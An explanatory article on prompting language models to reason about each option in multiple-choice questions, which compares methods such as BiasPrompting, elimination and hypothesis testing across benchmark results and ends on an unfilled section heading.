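# Asking language models to explain every answer option in multiple-choice questions

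## What does it mean to make a model reason about every option?

A multiple-choice question comes with a short list of possible answers, called options, one of which counts as correct. The wrong options are called distractors, and a careful examiner writes each one to look right to a student with a particular misunderstanding. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army tried it at scale in 1917, and machines that could grade the answer sheets later led schools and universities to adopt it.

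Easy grading also explains why multiple-choice questions are popular for testing language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer or continue the text they receive (the prompt). Comparing a letter with an answer key takes no judgement. By Balepur and colleagues' count, 71% of the tasks OpenAI reported for its model GPT-4 in 2023 were multiple-choice.

Blind guessing among n options succeeds 1/n of the time on average, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A score is hard to interpret without knowing this chance rate. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard for 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first in September 2026 with 95.45%. OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5 scored 30.56%, less than six points above guessing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, rescales such scores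 so that guessing counts as zero. The simplest formula for this is (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), which turns the two scores into about 94% and 7%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the best ones already score close to the maximum. A new instruction can't add much to a score of 95%, so a large gain in accuracy would have to come from weaker models or harder questions.

Most models now write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained it by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, but a plain instruction can also work. Vals AI's GPQA prompt includes the words "Reason through your answer step-by-step". The prompt for SimpleBench, a test with six options per question, has a similar line, which Epoch AI says is there for models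 without training in reasoning. (Reasoning models don't need this line because their developers have trained them to produce a long chain of thought by default.) Neither prompt mentions the wrong options. Written reasoning with no instruction to discuss every option is ordinary chain of thought, the baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat.

The number of options an ordinary chain of thought covers depends on the question. In one worked example from Wei and colleagues, about the number of keystrokes needed to type the numbers from 1 to 500, the reasoning adds up the digits to get 1,392 and doesn't mention the other four options. In another, about where Sammy should go to find people, the reasoning rules out a race track, a desert, an apartment and a roadblock in a single sentence, leaving "populated areas" as the answer. Of the five worked examples that Vals AI prints with its GPQA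 prompt, four go straight to the answer, and only one, on inherited mitochondrial mutations, discusses each option.

A model can go straight to the answer when exactly one option is right and its derivation is sound, since the other options must then be wrong. This approach is less reliable when the derivation is shaky, or when several options are defensible and the model must compare them to find the best. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bias, Less Bias*, observe that models often give reasons only for the option they choose. In their example, a model was asked where to find magazines alongside many other printed works. It chose "doctor", presumably because of the magazines in waiting rooms, without properly considering "bookstore". They use the example as motivation and don't report how often this happens.

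### Six ways of asking

Per-option reasoning is any procedure that makes the model write reasoning about each option. A school physics question can illustrate its different forms. Ice floats in a glass filled to the brim with water. When the ice melts, does the water level (A) rise, (B) fall, (C) stay the same, or (D) rise and then fall?

The answer is C. Suppose the ice weighs 92 grams. While it floats, it pushes aside its own weight of water, which is 92 cubic centimetres. The ice takes up about 100 cubic centimetres, so about 8 stick out above the surface. When it melts, it becomes 92 grams of water, which exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. Each wrong option still has something true behind it. Part of the ice is above the water, which makes A tempting. Ice shrinks when it melts, which suggests B. Very cold water contracts a little as it warms to 4 °C, which gives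 D some support.

| Form | Sample prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral analysis | "For each option, write what speaks for it and what speaks against it. Then answer." | Text on every option in one place, for comparison |
| Arguing for each option | "Explain why A is the correct answer." The same for B, C and D, then: "Given these four arguments, choose." | Facts the model might not have recalled for an option it did not favour |
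| Refuting each wrong option | "Choose an answer, but first state why each of the other options is wrong." | A stated ground for every rejection |
| Elimination with deletion | "Which option is most clearly wrong?" Delete it and ask again. | A changed question, with fewer options |
| Separate verdicts | "When the ice melts, the water level rises. True or false?" One such prompt per option. | Four changed questions, and no comparison |
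| Explanation after the answer | "Answer with one letter. Then explain why the other options are wrong." | Text for the reader, once the letter is fixed |

In a neutral analysis of the melting ice, the model would note under A that some ice stands above the surface and that this ice also shrinks, and it could repeat the second point under B. Whether the model writes such an analysis depends on the wording of the prompt. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) has a prompt with the right questions for per-option reasoning (do the facts support each option, contradict it, or leave the matter open?), but the prompt ends by requesting only the option's number. A model that complies writes no analysis, and any weighing of the options stays inside the model.

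Arguing for each option differs from the other methods because it makes the model defend answers that it may judge false. In Vu and colleagues' procedure, the model sees the question with one option at a time and writes a sentence "proving" that the option is correct. It then receives the question with all the options and arguments, and chooses an answer. For the melting ice, the argument for B would mention the shrinkage, which a model that quickly answers "rise" might have missed and which helps to explain why C is right. But the final prompt would also contain three arguments for false conclusions. The arguments may also be similar in quality. In the printed example, which asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, the arguments for "bank" and "library" are nearly the same sentence about controlling the flow of people.

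A refutation is a stated reason why an option is wrong. It is valid only if the reason is true and rules the option out. A valid refutation of option A is "The meltwater exactly fills the space that the floating ice took up, so there is none left over to raise the level". *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) uses a prompt for GPQA under which the model must not trust a proposed answer until it has independently justified "why competing options fail".

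A model might also refute A by writing, "Ice shrinks as it melts, so the level falls." It is right to reject A, and it starts from a true fact, but its conclusion is false and would make B the answer. The shrinkage only makes up for the part of the ice that was above the surface. If the model then chooses C, its answer is correct but contradicts its explanation. A reader who checks only whether the model rejected A will miss the contradiction.

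Elimination means identifying wrong options first and choosing among those left. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) defines it as a strategy in which the model aims to pick an incorrect option, ideally repeating this until one remains. In the ice example, a model might drop D, then B, leaving a simpler choice between A and C. But if it drops C, the correct answer, in the first round, better reasoning in later rounds can't recover it.

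A model can eliminate options without giving reasons. In *PoE*, Ma and Du (2023) have a model score each option by how probable it finds that option as the answer, then discard every option that scores below the average. If the log-probabilities were −1.2 for A, −2.9 for B, −0.9 for C and −3.4 for D, the average would be −2.1, and B and D would be discarded. Ma and Du then replace the text of B and D with a placeholder and tell the model to ignore it. They preferred this to deleting the options, which would require relettering the list, and found a negligible difference in performance. The procedure never has the model explain why B is wrong, so it is elimination but not per-option reasoning, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

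Asking for separate verdicts changes the question the most. A verdict here is the model's judgement that a single option is right or wrong, made without seeing the alternatives. This resembles older practice. According to Balepur and colleagues, researchers usually scored options one at a time until Robinson and Wingate showed in 2023 that a prompt with the whole list was easy to score and closer to a human exam. Four independent verdicts on the ice question can include two "true" answers or none, so the evaluator needs a rule for choosing one option. The chance of guessing correctly also falls, from one in four for picking a letter to one in sixteen for getting all four verdicts right by coin flip. And a question that asks for the *best* answer stops making sense when split up, because a weaker option can also be true. Sammy, for example, can find some people at a race track too.

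Explanations written after the answer cannot change the letter the model has already given. Wei and colleagues found that when the chain of thought came after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no chain of thought. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) adds that models that have answered wrongly tend to reason wrongly afterwards, even when they could have reasoned correctly before answering.

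All the forms that ask for written reasons also make the output longer, and length could help by itself, since a model does more computation the more it writes. Wei and colleagues tested a version of this on school mathematics with two large Google models of the time, LaMDA and PaLM. They had the models print a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem called for, before answering. Accuracy stayed about the same as with no reasoning. This doesn't show whether a longer *ordinary* chain of thought would have done as well as one that covers every option, so an experiment has to control for that separately.

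### Where the idea came from

People were writing reasons for and against answer options before anyone routinely asked models to. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) introduced CoS-E, a set of explanations written by paid online workers for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The quality checks were light, requiring at least four words per explanation and sending back stock phrases such as "this is the only option that is correct". In 2021, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced ECQA, which covers the same kind of question but gives a reason for the correct option and reasons against the other four. *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (2021) describes a Chinese dataset in which medical experts explain why the right option is right and the others are wrong.

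*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compared the two CommonsenseQA explanation sets on 120 questions. Raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations. They also judged that 83.3% of the ECQA explanations gave away the correct answer, compared with 43.3% for CoS-E. Giving away the answer is fine in an explanation written for people, but it is a risk when training a model, especially because every ECQA explanation starts with the correct option. The model can learn to use the opening sentence and ignore the rest.

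The human refutations are not always valid either. Sun and colleagues reprint one explanation that gives "office" as the place where adults use glue sticks and rejects the classroom because adults do not go there, although teachers do. In another, quoted in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), the writer accepts that a cat can meow but denies that it can see the king. This is partly because several CommonsenseQA items have more than one defensible answer, and a worker who must refute a defensible option has to invent a reason.

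*Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Models on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (Nunes, Primi and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that prompted models to explain every option. It tested three OpenAI models on the 118 questions that needed no image from the 2022 ENEM, the national exam for admission to Brazilian universities. Each question had five options. In one condition, the prompt included three solved questions with only their answers. In another, it included the same three questions with explanations adapted from high-school teachers' discussions, and an instruction to point out the options that make sense, choose the correct one and justify it, and finish by "justifying why the other alternatives are incorrect". In the explanation for a question about informal style, for instance, hyperbole and metaphor both look correct, but metaphor is the better answer because the text has too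 little hyperbole to emphasize it. The other three options are then ruled out. When the models were tested on one of the three solved questions, the researchers left that question out of the prompt's examples.

| Model | Answers only | With explanations | Change, mathematics (22 questions) | Change, other subjects (96 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.51% | 87.29% | +5 | +3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.27% | 73.73% | +4 | −7 |
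| code-davinci-002 | 72.88% | 70.34% | +5 | −8 |

GPT-4 answered eight more questions correctly overall, while each of the older models answered three fewer. All three improved in mathematics, where working step by step is known to help and where the solved example calculates the tiled area of five swimming pools and picks the smallest. In the other subjects, where rejecting distractors depends more on argument, the older models got worse and GPT-4 improved only in natural science. This suggests that the calculation accounted for most of the improvement, but Nunes and colleagues can't confirm it because they didn't test ordinary chain of thought without reasons against the distractors. Their format also puts those reasons after the model has named its choice.

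This order still appears in *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a large collection of synthetic science text for training models. Its template for dialogues between a student and an assistant about multiple-choice questions includes the instruction "Always analyze the correct option first, then the incorrect ones."

### Accuracy, consistency and valid reasons

Researchers testing these forms measure different things, and a gain on one measure may not bring a gain on another. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's final choice matches the answer key, so it depends on the key being right. Balepur and colleagues cite a study of commonsense questions in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than a fifth of the time.

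A model is consistent if it gives the same answer when the question changes in a way that should not matter. If the ice question is repeated with "stay the same" under A and "rise" under C, a consistent model that first answered "stay the same" will switch from C to A. A model that chooses C again shows order sensitivity, meaning its answer changes when the same options appear in another order or under other letters. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* uses another check, which offers two options and asks once for the right one and once for the wrong one. The model should choose a different option each time. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong every time if it consistently answers that melting ice raises the level.

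The validity of refutations is the hardest to measure because answer keys don't include it. Balepur and colleagues, who want more tests to ask for justified answers, give an example in which a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It chooses "fuel" and then correctly explains that they are forms of energy. The model that reaches C by claiming the water level falls does the reverse, giving the right answer for a wrong reason. Somebody has to read the explanation to catch either case. A question with four options has three refutations to check, and each needs a grader who knows that the shrinking ice was partly above the surface.

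## Does arguing for every option raise accuracy?

The most direct test of arguing for each option is BiasPrompting, which Vu and colleagues published in November 2025. The method is named for the bias it deliberately introduces by making the model argue for every option in turn. They hypothesize that a model often has relevant knowledge about an option but doesn't retrieve it when given only a few words of answer text. Arguing for the option should bring that knowledge into the prompt, where the model can use it.

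A question with five options takes six prompts, one for each single-sentence argument and one for the final choice. Each argument prompt shows only one option, so the model can't compare it with the others, for example by arguing that a bank needs more security than a library. It could also write little in support of an option like "none of the above". The final prompt doesn't tell the model to look for flaws in the arguments, and in the main experiment the model answers without further reasoning.

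Vu and colleagues tested three small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, DeepSeek-7B-chat and Gemma-7B-It. Each has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They compared BiasPrompting with a direct answer and with ordinary chain of thought on five tests. Three of these are CommonsenseQA; StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that require several unstated reasoning steps; and PIQA, which asks which of two ways of doing a physical task works. The other two, on dates and on judgements about causes, are much smaller. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent for the direct answer, chain of thought and BiasPrompting, in that order.

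| Test (options, questions) | Mistral | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (5, 1,221) | 65.1 / 67.1 / 66.0 | 50.1 / 49.3 / 48.5 | 27.0 / 38.0 / 38.7 |
| StrategyQA (2, 2,290) | 63.8 / 52.8 / 67.7 | 57.1 / 52.7 / 57.5 | 48.5 / 44.4 / 49.1 |
| PIQA (2, 1,838) | 75.1 / 70.5 / 74.2 | 64.8 / 63.8 / 64.9 | 48.9 / 51.0 / 54.2 |
| Date Understanding (6, 250) | 35.6 / 32.0 / 40.0 | 37.6 / 36.4 / 40.0 | 20.0 / 27.6 / 23.2 |
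| Causal Judgement (2, 187) | 53.5 / 54.6 / 62.6 | 53.5 / 49.7 / 55.6 | 51.9 / 38.0 / 51.9 |

BiasPrompting beat the direct answer in 12 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in two (Mistral on PIQA and DeepSeek on CommonsenseQA). It also beat chain of thought in 12. However, many of the differences are tiny, and the chain-of-thought scores are strangely low.

### Which gains are larger than chance?

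Vu and colleagues state that all their reported improvements are statistically significant by a two-proportion z-test. This test asks how large a difference is compared with the differences that chance alone would produce between two equally good methods. When both methods answer n questions, the formula is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p is their average. By the usual standard, which Vu and colleagues also use, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

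Mistral's accuracy on StrategyQA rises from 0.638 with the direct answer to 0.677, and this gain passes the significance test. The average of the two accuracies, p, is 0.6575. With 2,290 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6575 × 0.3425 / 2,290), or about 0.0140. Dividing the gain of 0.039 by this gives z ≈ 2.8.

DeepSeek's 0.1-point gain on PIQA, about two questions out of 1,838, is not statistically significant (z ≈ 0.06). A gain on that test would have to exceed three points to be significant. Neither of Mistral's larger gains is significant either. Its rise from 35.6% to 40.0% on the date questions amounts to 11 questions out of 250 (z ≈ 1.0), and its 9.1-point gain on Causal Judgement comes from a test with only 187 questions (z ≈ 1.8).

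By the same calculation, three of the twelve cells show a significant gain over the direct answer: Mistral on StrategyQA, and Gemma on CommonsenseQA and PIQA. The claim that all the gains are significant is therefore wrong. Gemma's 11.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA is the largest in the table, but ordinary chain of thought produced a gain nearly as large. On PIQA, Gemma rose from slightly below chance (50%) to about four points above it.

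This kind of z-test assumes the two methods answered separate sets of questions. They answered the same ones, so a paired test would suit the data better. A paired test uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong, and it can detect smaller differences when the methods mostly agree. It might show that some of the middling gains are statistically significant, but not DeepSeek's gain on PIQA. If BiasPrompting had corrected two answers there and spoiled none, both changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

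Vu and colleagues also tried three random orderings of the options. For all three models, BiasPrompting had a higher median accuracy than the direct answer, and its accuracy varied less between orderings. They didn't include chain of thought in this test, and three orderings give only a rough estimate of the spread. Total accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found that asking the small model Llama-3.1-8B to reason made its accuracy much more even across the positions of the correct option. Its answer still changed with the order on 53% of questions, compared with 55% without reasoning.

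### A weak baseline, or answers that a program could not read?

Chain of thought was less accurate than answering directly in 10 of the 15 model-dataset pairs. The most striking case is Mistral on StrategyQA, where accuracy fell from 63.8% with a direct answer to 52.8% with chain of thought. BiasPrompting's 67.7% is therefore 15 points above chain of thought but only four points above the direct answer. Five of BiasPrompting's twelve gains over chain of thought are significant by the z-test, and in all five, chain of thought had done worse than the direct answer.

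Some of the baseline scores are too low to be easily explained by poor reasoning. Gemma with chain of thought scored 38.0% on Causal Judgement, where every question has two options. Random guessing on 187 such questions would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand attempts. Vu and colleagues use a program to find the answer in each reply and count it as correct only if it exactly matches the key. If the program fails to find the answer, which is more likely when the reply is long, the reply counts as wrong even if the model chose correctly. They don't report how often the program failed.

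Adding chain of thought to the last step of BiasPrompting changed accuracy only slightly in five of six cases, by between −1.3 and +0.9 points. In the sixth, DeepSeek's accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 57.5% to 46.1%, again below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the added reasoning made the model's answers much worse, or the scoring program misread many of them.

Other researchers have seen answer extraction cause a loss like this. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on medical questions from African countries, with and without asking for an explanation. Of the 17 models with both scores, 13 did worse when they had to explain. Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 73.3% to 68.9%, and GPT-4o from 85.0% to 82.8%. The prompt asks for the option first and the reason afterwards, so the explanation could hardly have changed the choice.

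Olatunji and colleagues attribute the losses in accuracy to the program that extracted the answers. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, often began with "The most appropriate..." followed by the option's text, but the program searched for something like "Option B". With one version of the prompt, they counted 162 extraction errors for this model and 11 for GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o had so few, extraction errors probably don't explain every loss. Asking for a reason may also have changed which options the models chose.

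Molfese, Moroni and colleagues measured the problem more carefully in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025). They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of the general-knowledge exam MMLU. They scored the same replies twice, once with fixed text patterns such as "The answer is" and once with xFinder, a language model trained to find the chosen option in a reply.

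| Scoring method | Fixed answer format | Chain of thought | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 57.7% | 57.6% | −0.1 points |
| xFinder | 58.0% | 60.3% | +2.3 points |

The patterns used to extract answers found none in 8.2% of the chain-of-thought replies, compared with 0.6% of the fixed-format replies. This difference was enough to hide the whole benefit of reasoning. In science and mathematics, where the models gained most from reasoning, the patterns found no answer in 11.3% of the chain-of-thought replies.

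A language model used as an extractor can make the opposite mistake and find an answer in a reply that has no valid one. In one example, a reply works through four statements about a polynomial and declares A correct, then B, then C, then D. A human reader would say that it contains no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues constructed 1,000 replies with this fault, and the better version of xFinder labelled only 10.9% of them invalid. When they gave it deliberately ambiguous replies, it often chose an option anyway, and on two of the three tests up to 89.9% of its choices matched the answer key, apparently because it was solving the questions itself. A method that argues for each option naturally produces several sentences that call different options correct, so an evaluator who feeds the whole output to such an extractor could credit the model with answers it never gave.

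The direct answer isn't always a clean baseline either, since a model may reason without being told to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore uses two baselines for 29 open models. In one, the prompt requests only the final answer. In the other, the researchers write the opening words of the answer and stop the model after at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves almost no room for reasoning. They also average every result over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates because small changes in wording affect accuracy. Mistral's four-point gain on StrategyQA came from a single template and would be more convincing if it held up when averaged over many.

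### Would several ordinary chains do as well?

Vu and colleagues report that BiasPrompting generated far fewer tokens than chain of thought on all five tests, counting every prompt needed for an answer. They measured this with Gemma and present it as a plot. If this holds for the other models, longer output can't explain the gains, since each argument is only a sentence. But generating tokens is only part of the computation, because the model also has to read the question six times when there are five options, plus all the arguments at the end. Vu and colleagues attribute the savings to a "single-pass design", which seems inconsistent with a procedure that prompts the model separately for each option.

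The evidence lacks a comparison between BiasPrompting and several ordinary chains of thought of the same total length. Self-consistency, a standard way to combine such chains, has the model answer the question several times with some randomness and picks the most frequent answer. Like BiasPrompting, it gives the model more than one attempt at the question, but it doesn't make the model argue for options it would be unlikely to choose. If it did equally well with the same amount of generated text, there would be little reason to argue for every option.

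An earlier experiment, in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), comes close to this comparison. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 argued that each candidate answer was correct. A critic then attacked each argument, its defender replied, and a judge read the debates and chose an answer. The experiment also included a version without the debates, almost the same as BiasPrompting, in which the judge saw only the arguments. The table shows the accuracy on 300 questions from each of CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA, a four-option reading comprehension test.

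| Method with GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary chain of thought | 74.7% | 78.3% |
| Arguments shown straight to the judge | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Vote among seven ordinary chains | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| Arguments followed by debate | 79.3% | 82.7% |

With arguments alone, the model answered one more question correctly than with a single chain on CommonsenseQA and six fewer on CosmosQA. Voting among seven ordinary chains did better on both tests. The debate beat voting by six questions on each test, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 300 questions. It also used far more tokens. On CommonsenseQA it used about 2,468 per question, enough for about 24 chains, compared with 723 for voting.

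If the debate helped, it was probably because of the criticism. When Fang and colleagues tested debate on claims that were either true or false, defenders of the false verdict gave up their position about ten percentage points more often than defenders of the true one. A plausible argument for a wrong answer can stay convincing until someone checks it, and BiasPrompting's final prompt doesn't include an instruction to check the arguments.

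In a smaller test with 100 questions per dataset, accuracy fell as Fang and colleagues increased the number of answers the model had to defend, and two were enough for good results. They think too many false arguments confuse the model. A short list might also do well here because it always included the most frequent answer from three ordinary chains of thought, which had already helped narrow the options.

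Hanna and Feng more recently tested a related method on two commercial models and two small open ones. It shows the model one option at a time, asks for a score from 0 to 100 without an argument, and picks the option with the highest score. A question with four options therefore takes four prompts. Another of their methods also uses four prompts, but each shows the full question with the options in a different order. The model reasons about the question each time, and the majority answer is chosen. These are their results on 1,140 MMLU questions.

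| Method (prompts per question) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer (1) | 59.1% | 74.3% | 84.5% | 81.8% |
| Ordinary chain of thought (1) | 65.6% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 89.1% |
| Separate score for each option (4) | 55.9% | 67.5% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Vote among four reasoned answers (4) | 70.7% | 78.4% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

With the same number of prompts, the vote beat separate scoring by 4 to 15 points. The scores also often tied, and for Qwen and Llama the tie-breaking rule decided about one question in five. Because the model wrote no arguments, the comparison doesn't settle whether arguments help, but it shows how strong a simple vote can be. It also shows that chain of thought can help models of around 7 billion parameters, which makes the losses in the BiasPrompting baseline look even odder.

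### Assuming each option and looking for a contradiction

A model can also assume each option is true and try to refute it by checking whether it leads to something impossible. In the melting ice question, if the level rose, the meltwater would have to take up more room than the floating ice had displaced. But it takes up exactly the same room, so the level can't rise. BiasPrompting would have stopped at an argument for the rise.

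Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Hypothetical Deduction in Logical Inference*, built a method called LINA that tests each option as a hypothesis. The model first translates as much of the question as it can into formal logic and keeps the rest in ordinary language. It then draws one conclusion at a time from the hypothesis and the given facts. After each step, another call to the language model checks the conclusion for errors and can correct it. LINA rejects the option if it finds a contradiction and accepts it if the facts already support the conclusion. Otherwise the conclusion becomes the next hypothesis, up to a fixed number of steps. If several options remain, the model reviews their derivations and chooses by majority vote.

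The accuracy gains were large on ReClor and LogiQA, two sets of difficult logic questions with four options each. ReClor comes from admission tests for law and business schools, and LogiQA comes from civil service exams.

| Method | GPT-3.5, ReClor | GPT-3.5, LogiQA | GPT-4o, ReClor | GPT-4o, LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 51.5% | 31.9% | 71.3% | 54.4% |
| One ordinary chain of thought | 52.6% | 35.2% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
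| Vote among ten chains | 55.8% | 39.2% | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| LINA | 76.6% | 51.6% | 86.9% | 68.0% |

With GPT-4o, LINA beat a vote over ten reasoning chains by about nine points on both tests. On the 500 ReClor questions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z ≈ 3.6). This is stronger evidence than the BiasPrompting results, because the baselines behave as expected and include a vote. But the comparison doesn't control for the amount of text generated. LINA may need several deductions and several checks for each of four options, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reliability requires more computation.

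LINA also combines several ideas, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Without the translation into logic, GPT-4o still scored 83.4% on ReClor and 62.2% on LogiQA, a few points above voting. When Li and colleagues instead replaced hypothesis testing with a fixed number of reasoning steps, its scores fell to 76.4% and 43.6%. The LogiQA score is about 11 points below what GPT-4o gets by answering directly, so the replacement must itself have hurt accuracy. The drop therefore exaggerates the value of assuming each option true.

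Li and colleagues prove that if an option follows logically from the question, valid deductions from it can never reach a contradiction. This guarantee holds for correct options only if the model makes no mistakes, which is why the supervisor matters. The proof also doesn't cover every question in these tests. When a question asks which statement would best strengthen an argument, a wrong option may be compatible with the whole passage. No contradiction will turn up, so the model has to compare the remaining options in some other way.

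### How much room is left?

The models in the BiasPrompting experiment got between a quarter and four fifths of their questions wrong when answering directly. Recent models make far fewer mistakes on the usual tests. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of four models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, and on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge in many fields.

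| Model | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 71% |

A perfect method could add between 11 and 17 points on MMLU-Pro. The gain in practice would be smaller because some of the remaining errors will come from missing knowledge or faulty questions. SuperGPQA leaves more room for improvement, but a model that never learned an obscure fact won't necessarily find it by arguing for the option that contains it, and may invent support instead.

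Developers now build reasoning into their models, so a prompt to argue for every option has to raise accuracy beyond what that reasoning already achieves. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial problems, compares six models with their reasoning mode on and off. On its multiple-choice questions, turning reasoning on added about three and a half points on average, at roughly two and a half times the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points. With reasoning on, Opus could gain at most two more points on these questions from arguing for every option.

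Arguing for every option could make some reasoning models less accurate. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what one character believes another character believes. When reasoning models failed, they had often stopped following the story step by step and searched for superficial justifications for the options. They improved substantially when the researchers removed the options and asked for the answer directly, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. BiasPrompting deliberately has models write the kind of justification that seems to have misled the reasoning models here, but the researchers did not test such a prompt.

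A brief search of preprints found no direct test of per-option prompts on the reasoning models of 2026. MMLU-Pro, with roughly 12,000 questions, would be large enough for such a test. If a model scored 89% on it, the z-test would detect a gain of about 0.8 points.

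## Does eliminating wrong options work better than picking the right one?

A language model can eliminate options by explaining why they are wrong, or a program can delete the options the model rates least likely and ask again. Explaining why options are wrong has mostly lowered accuracy, while deleting unlikely options has usually raised it a little.

### Naming the wrong option

The most direct comparison comes from *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, which Balepur, Palta and Rudinger released in 2023 and published in 2024. They took 500 questions from each of four tests: CommonsenseQA, Social IQa (on social situations), and ARC and OpenBookQA (both on school science). For each question, they kept the correct option and one wrong option chosen at random. With only two options, identifying the wrong one also identifies the right one, and random guessing is right half the time on either task. Each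 prompt had ten worked examples and asked for either the correct option or the incorrect one. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent with chain of thought, first for choosing the right option and then for eliminating the wrong one.

| Model (2023) | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa | ARC | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 86.2 / 45.8 | 75.8 / 54.8 | 78.7 / 49.4 | 85.1 / 59.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 91.6 / 80.8 | 85.3 / 79.6 | 93.8 / 87.8 | 92.4 / 82.4 |
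| Falcon 180B | 92.6 / 78.6 | 84.2 / 71.7 | 91.2 / 82.2 | 93.2 / 81.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.7 / 85.3 | 86.5 / 74.8 | 94.8 / 85.5 | 91.1 / 85.3 |

Eliminating wrong options was less accurate than picking the right one on every test for all seven models, with and without chain of thought. The gap was generally smaller for larger models. On CommonsenseQA with chain of thought, it was 40 points for the smallest LLaMA-2 and 11 for the largest. Some small models did far worse than guessing. Without chain of thought, LLaMA-2 13B identified the wrong option on only 26.6% of the CommonsenseQA questions, so on most of the others it presumably gave the right option, as if the prompt had asked for that.

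Writing out reasons didn't reliably help with elimination. It raised LLaMA-2's accuracy in 10 of 12 cases, GPT-3.5's in two of four, and Falcon's in none. Falcon 180B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA dropped from 91.2% to 78.6% when the model had to explain why an option was wrong.

The two strategies also disagreed more often than chance variation in the replies can explain. On CommonsenseQA with chain of thought, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 97.6% of the time when it chose directly twice, but direct choice and elimination agreed on only 86.0% of questions. The difference in accuracy explains part of this disagreement, since two strategies that are right 93.7% and 85.3% of the time can agree on at most 91.6% of two-option questions. The remaining disagreement means elimination was sometimes right when direct choice was wrong, so it wasn't simply a worse version of the same reasoning.

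Balepur, Palta and Rudinger read 50 explanations from failed eliminations by the largest models. Most had one of two faults. The first was arguing that an option was right and then labelling it wrong. Asked whether nucleic acid or carbohydrate has no carbon-nitrogen bond, a model correctly explained that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, then gave "carbohydrate" as the incorrect answer. Many such cases involved questions containing "not", where elimination adds a second negation. The other common fault was bad reasoning. Asked whether sand or grass retains more of the Sun's energy, a model rejected sand, the correct answer, because sand conducts heat poorly.

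The worked examples made the task harder by explaining why an option was wrong without discussing the other one. The researchers wanted to avoid empty explanations such as "The answer is A, so B is incorrect", but some options are very hard to refute without mentioning the answer. For the question "What is 2+2\*2?" with the options 4 and 6, the obvious reason for rejecting 4 is that the answer is 6. Elimination can't be a shortcut here, since the model has to solve the problem first and then name the option that doesn't match. The melting ice question is similar, because the fact that refutes "rise" (the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up) also gives the answer.

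The researchers left out mathematics tests for this reason, but everyday questions can have the same problem. In one of their worked examples, the question is what a family might do together on waking, and the reason given for rejecting "go for a walk" is that the family is tired and indoors. That makes a walk less likely than breakfast, but still possible.

The researchers suspect that models are bad at elimination because their training text has many explanations of right answers and few of wrong ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

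### Do newer models do better?

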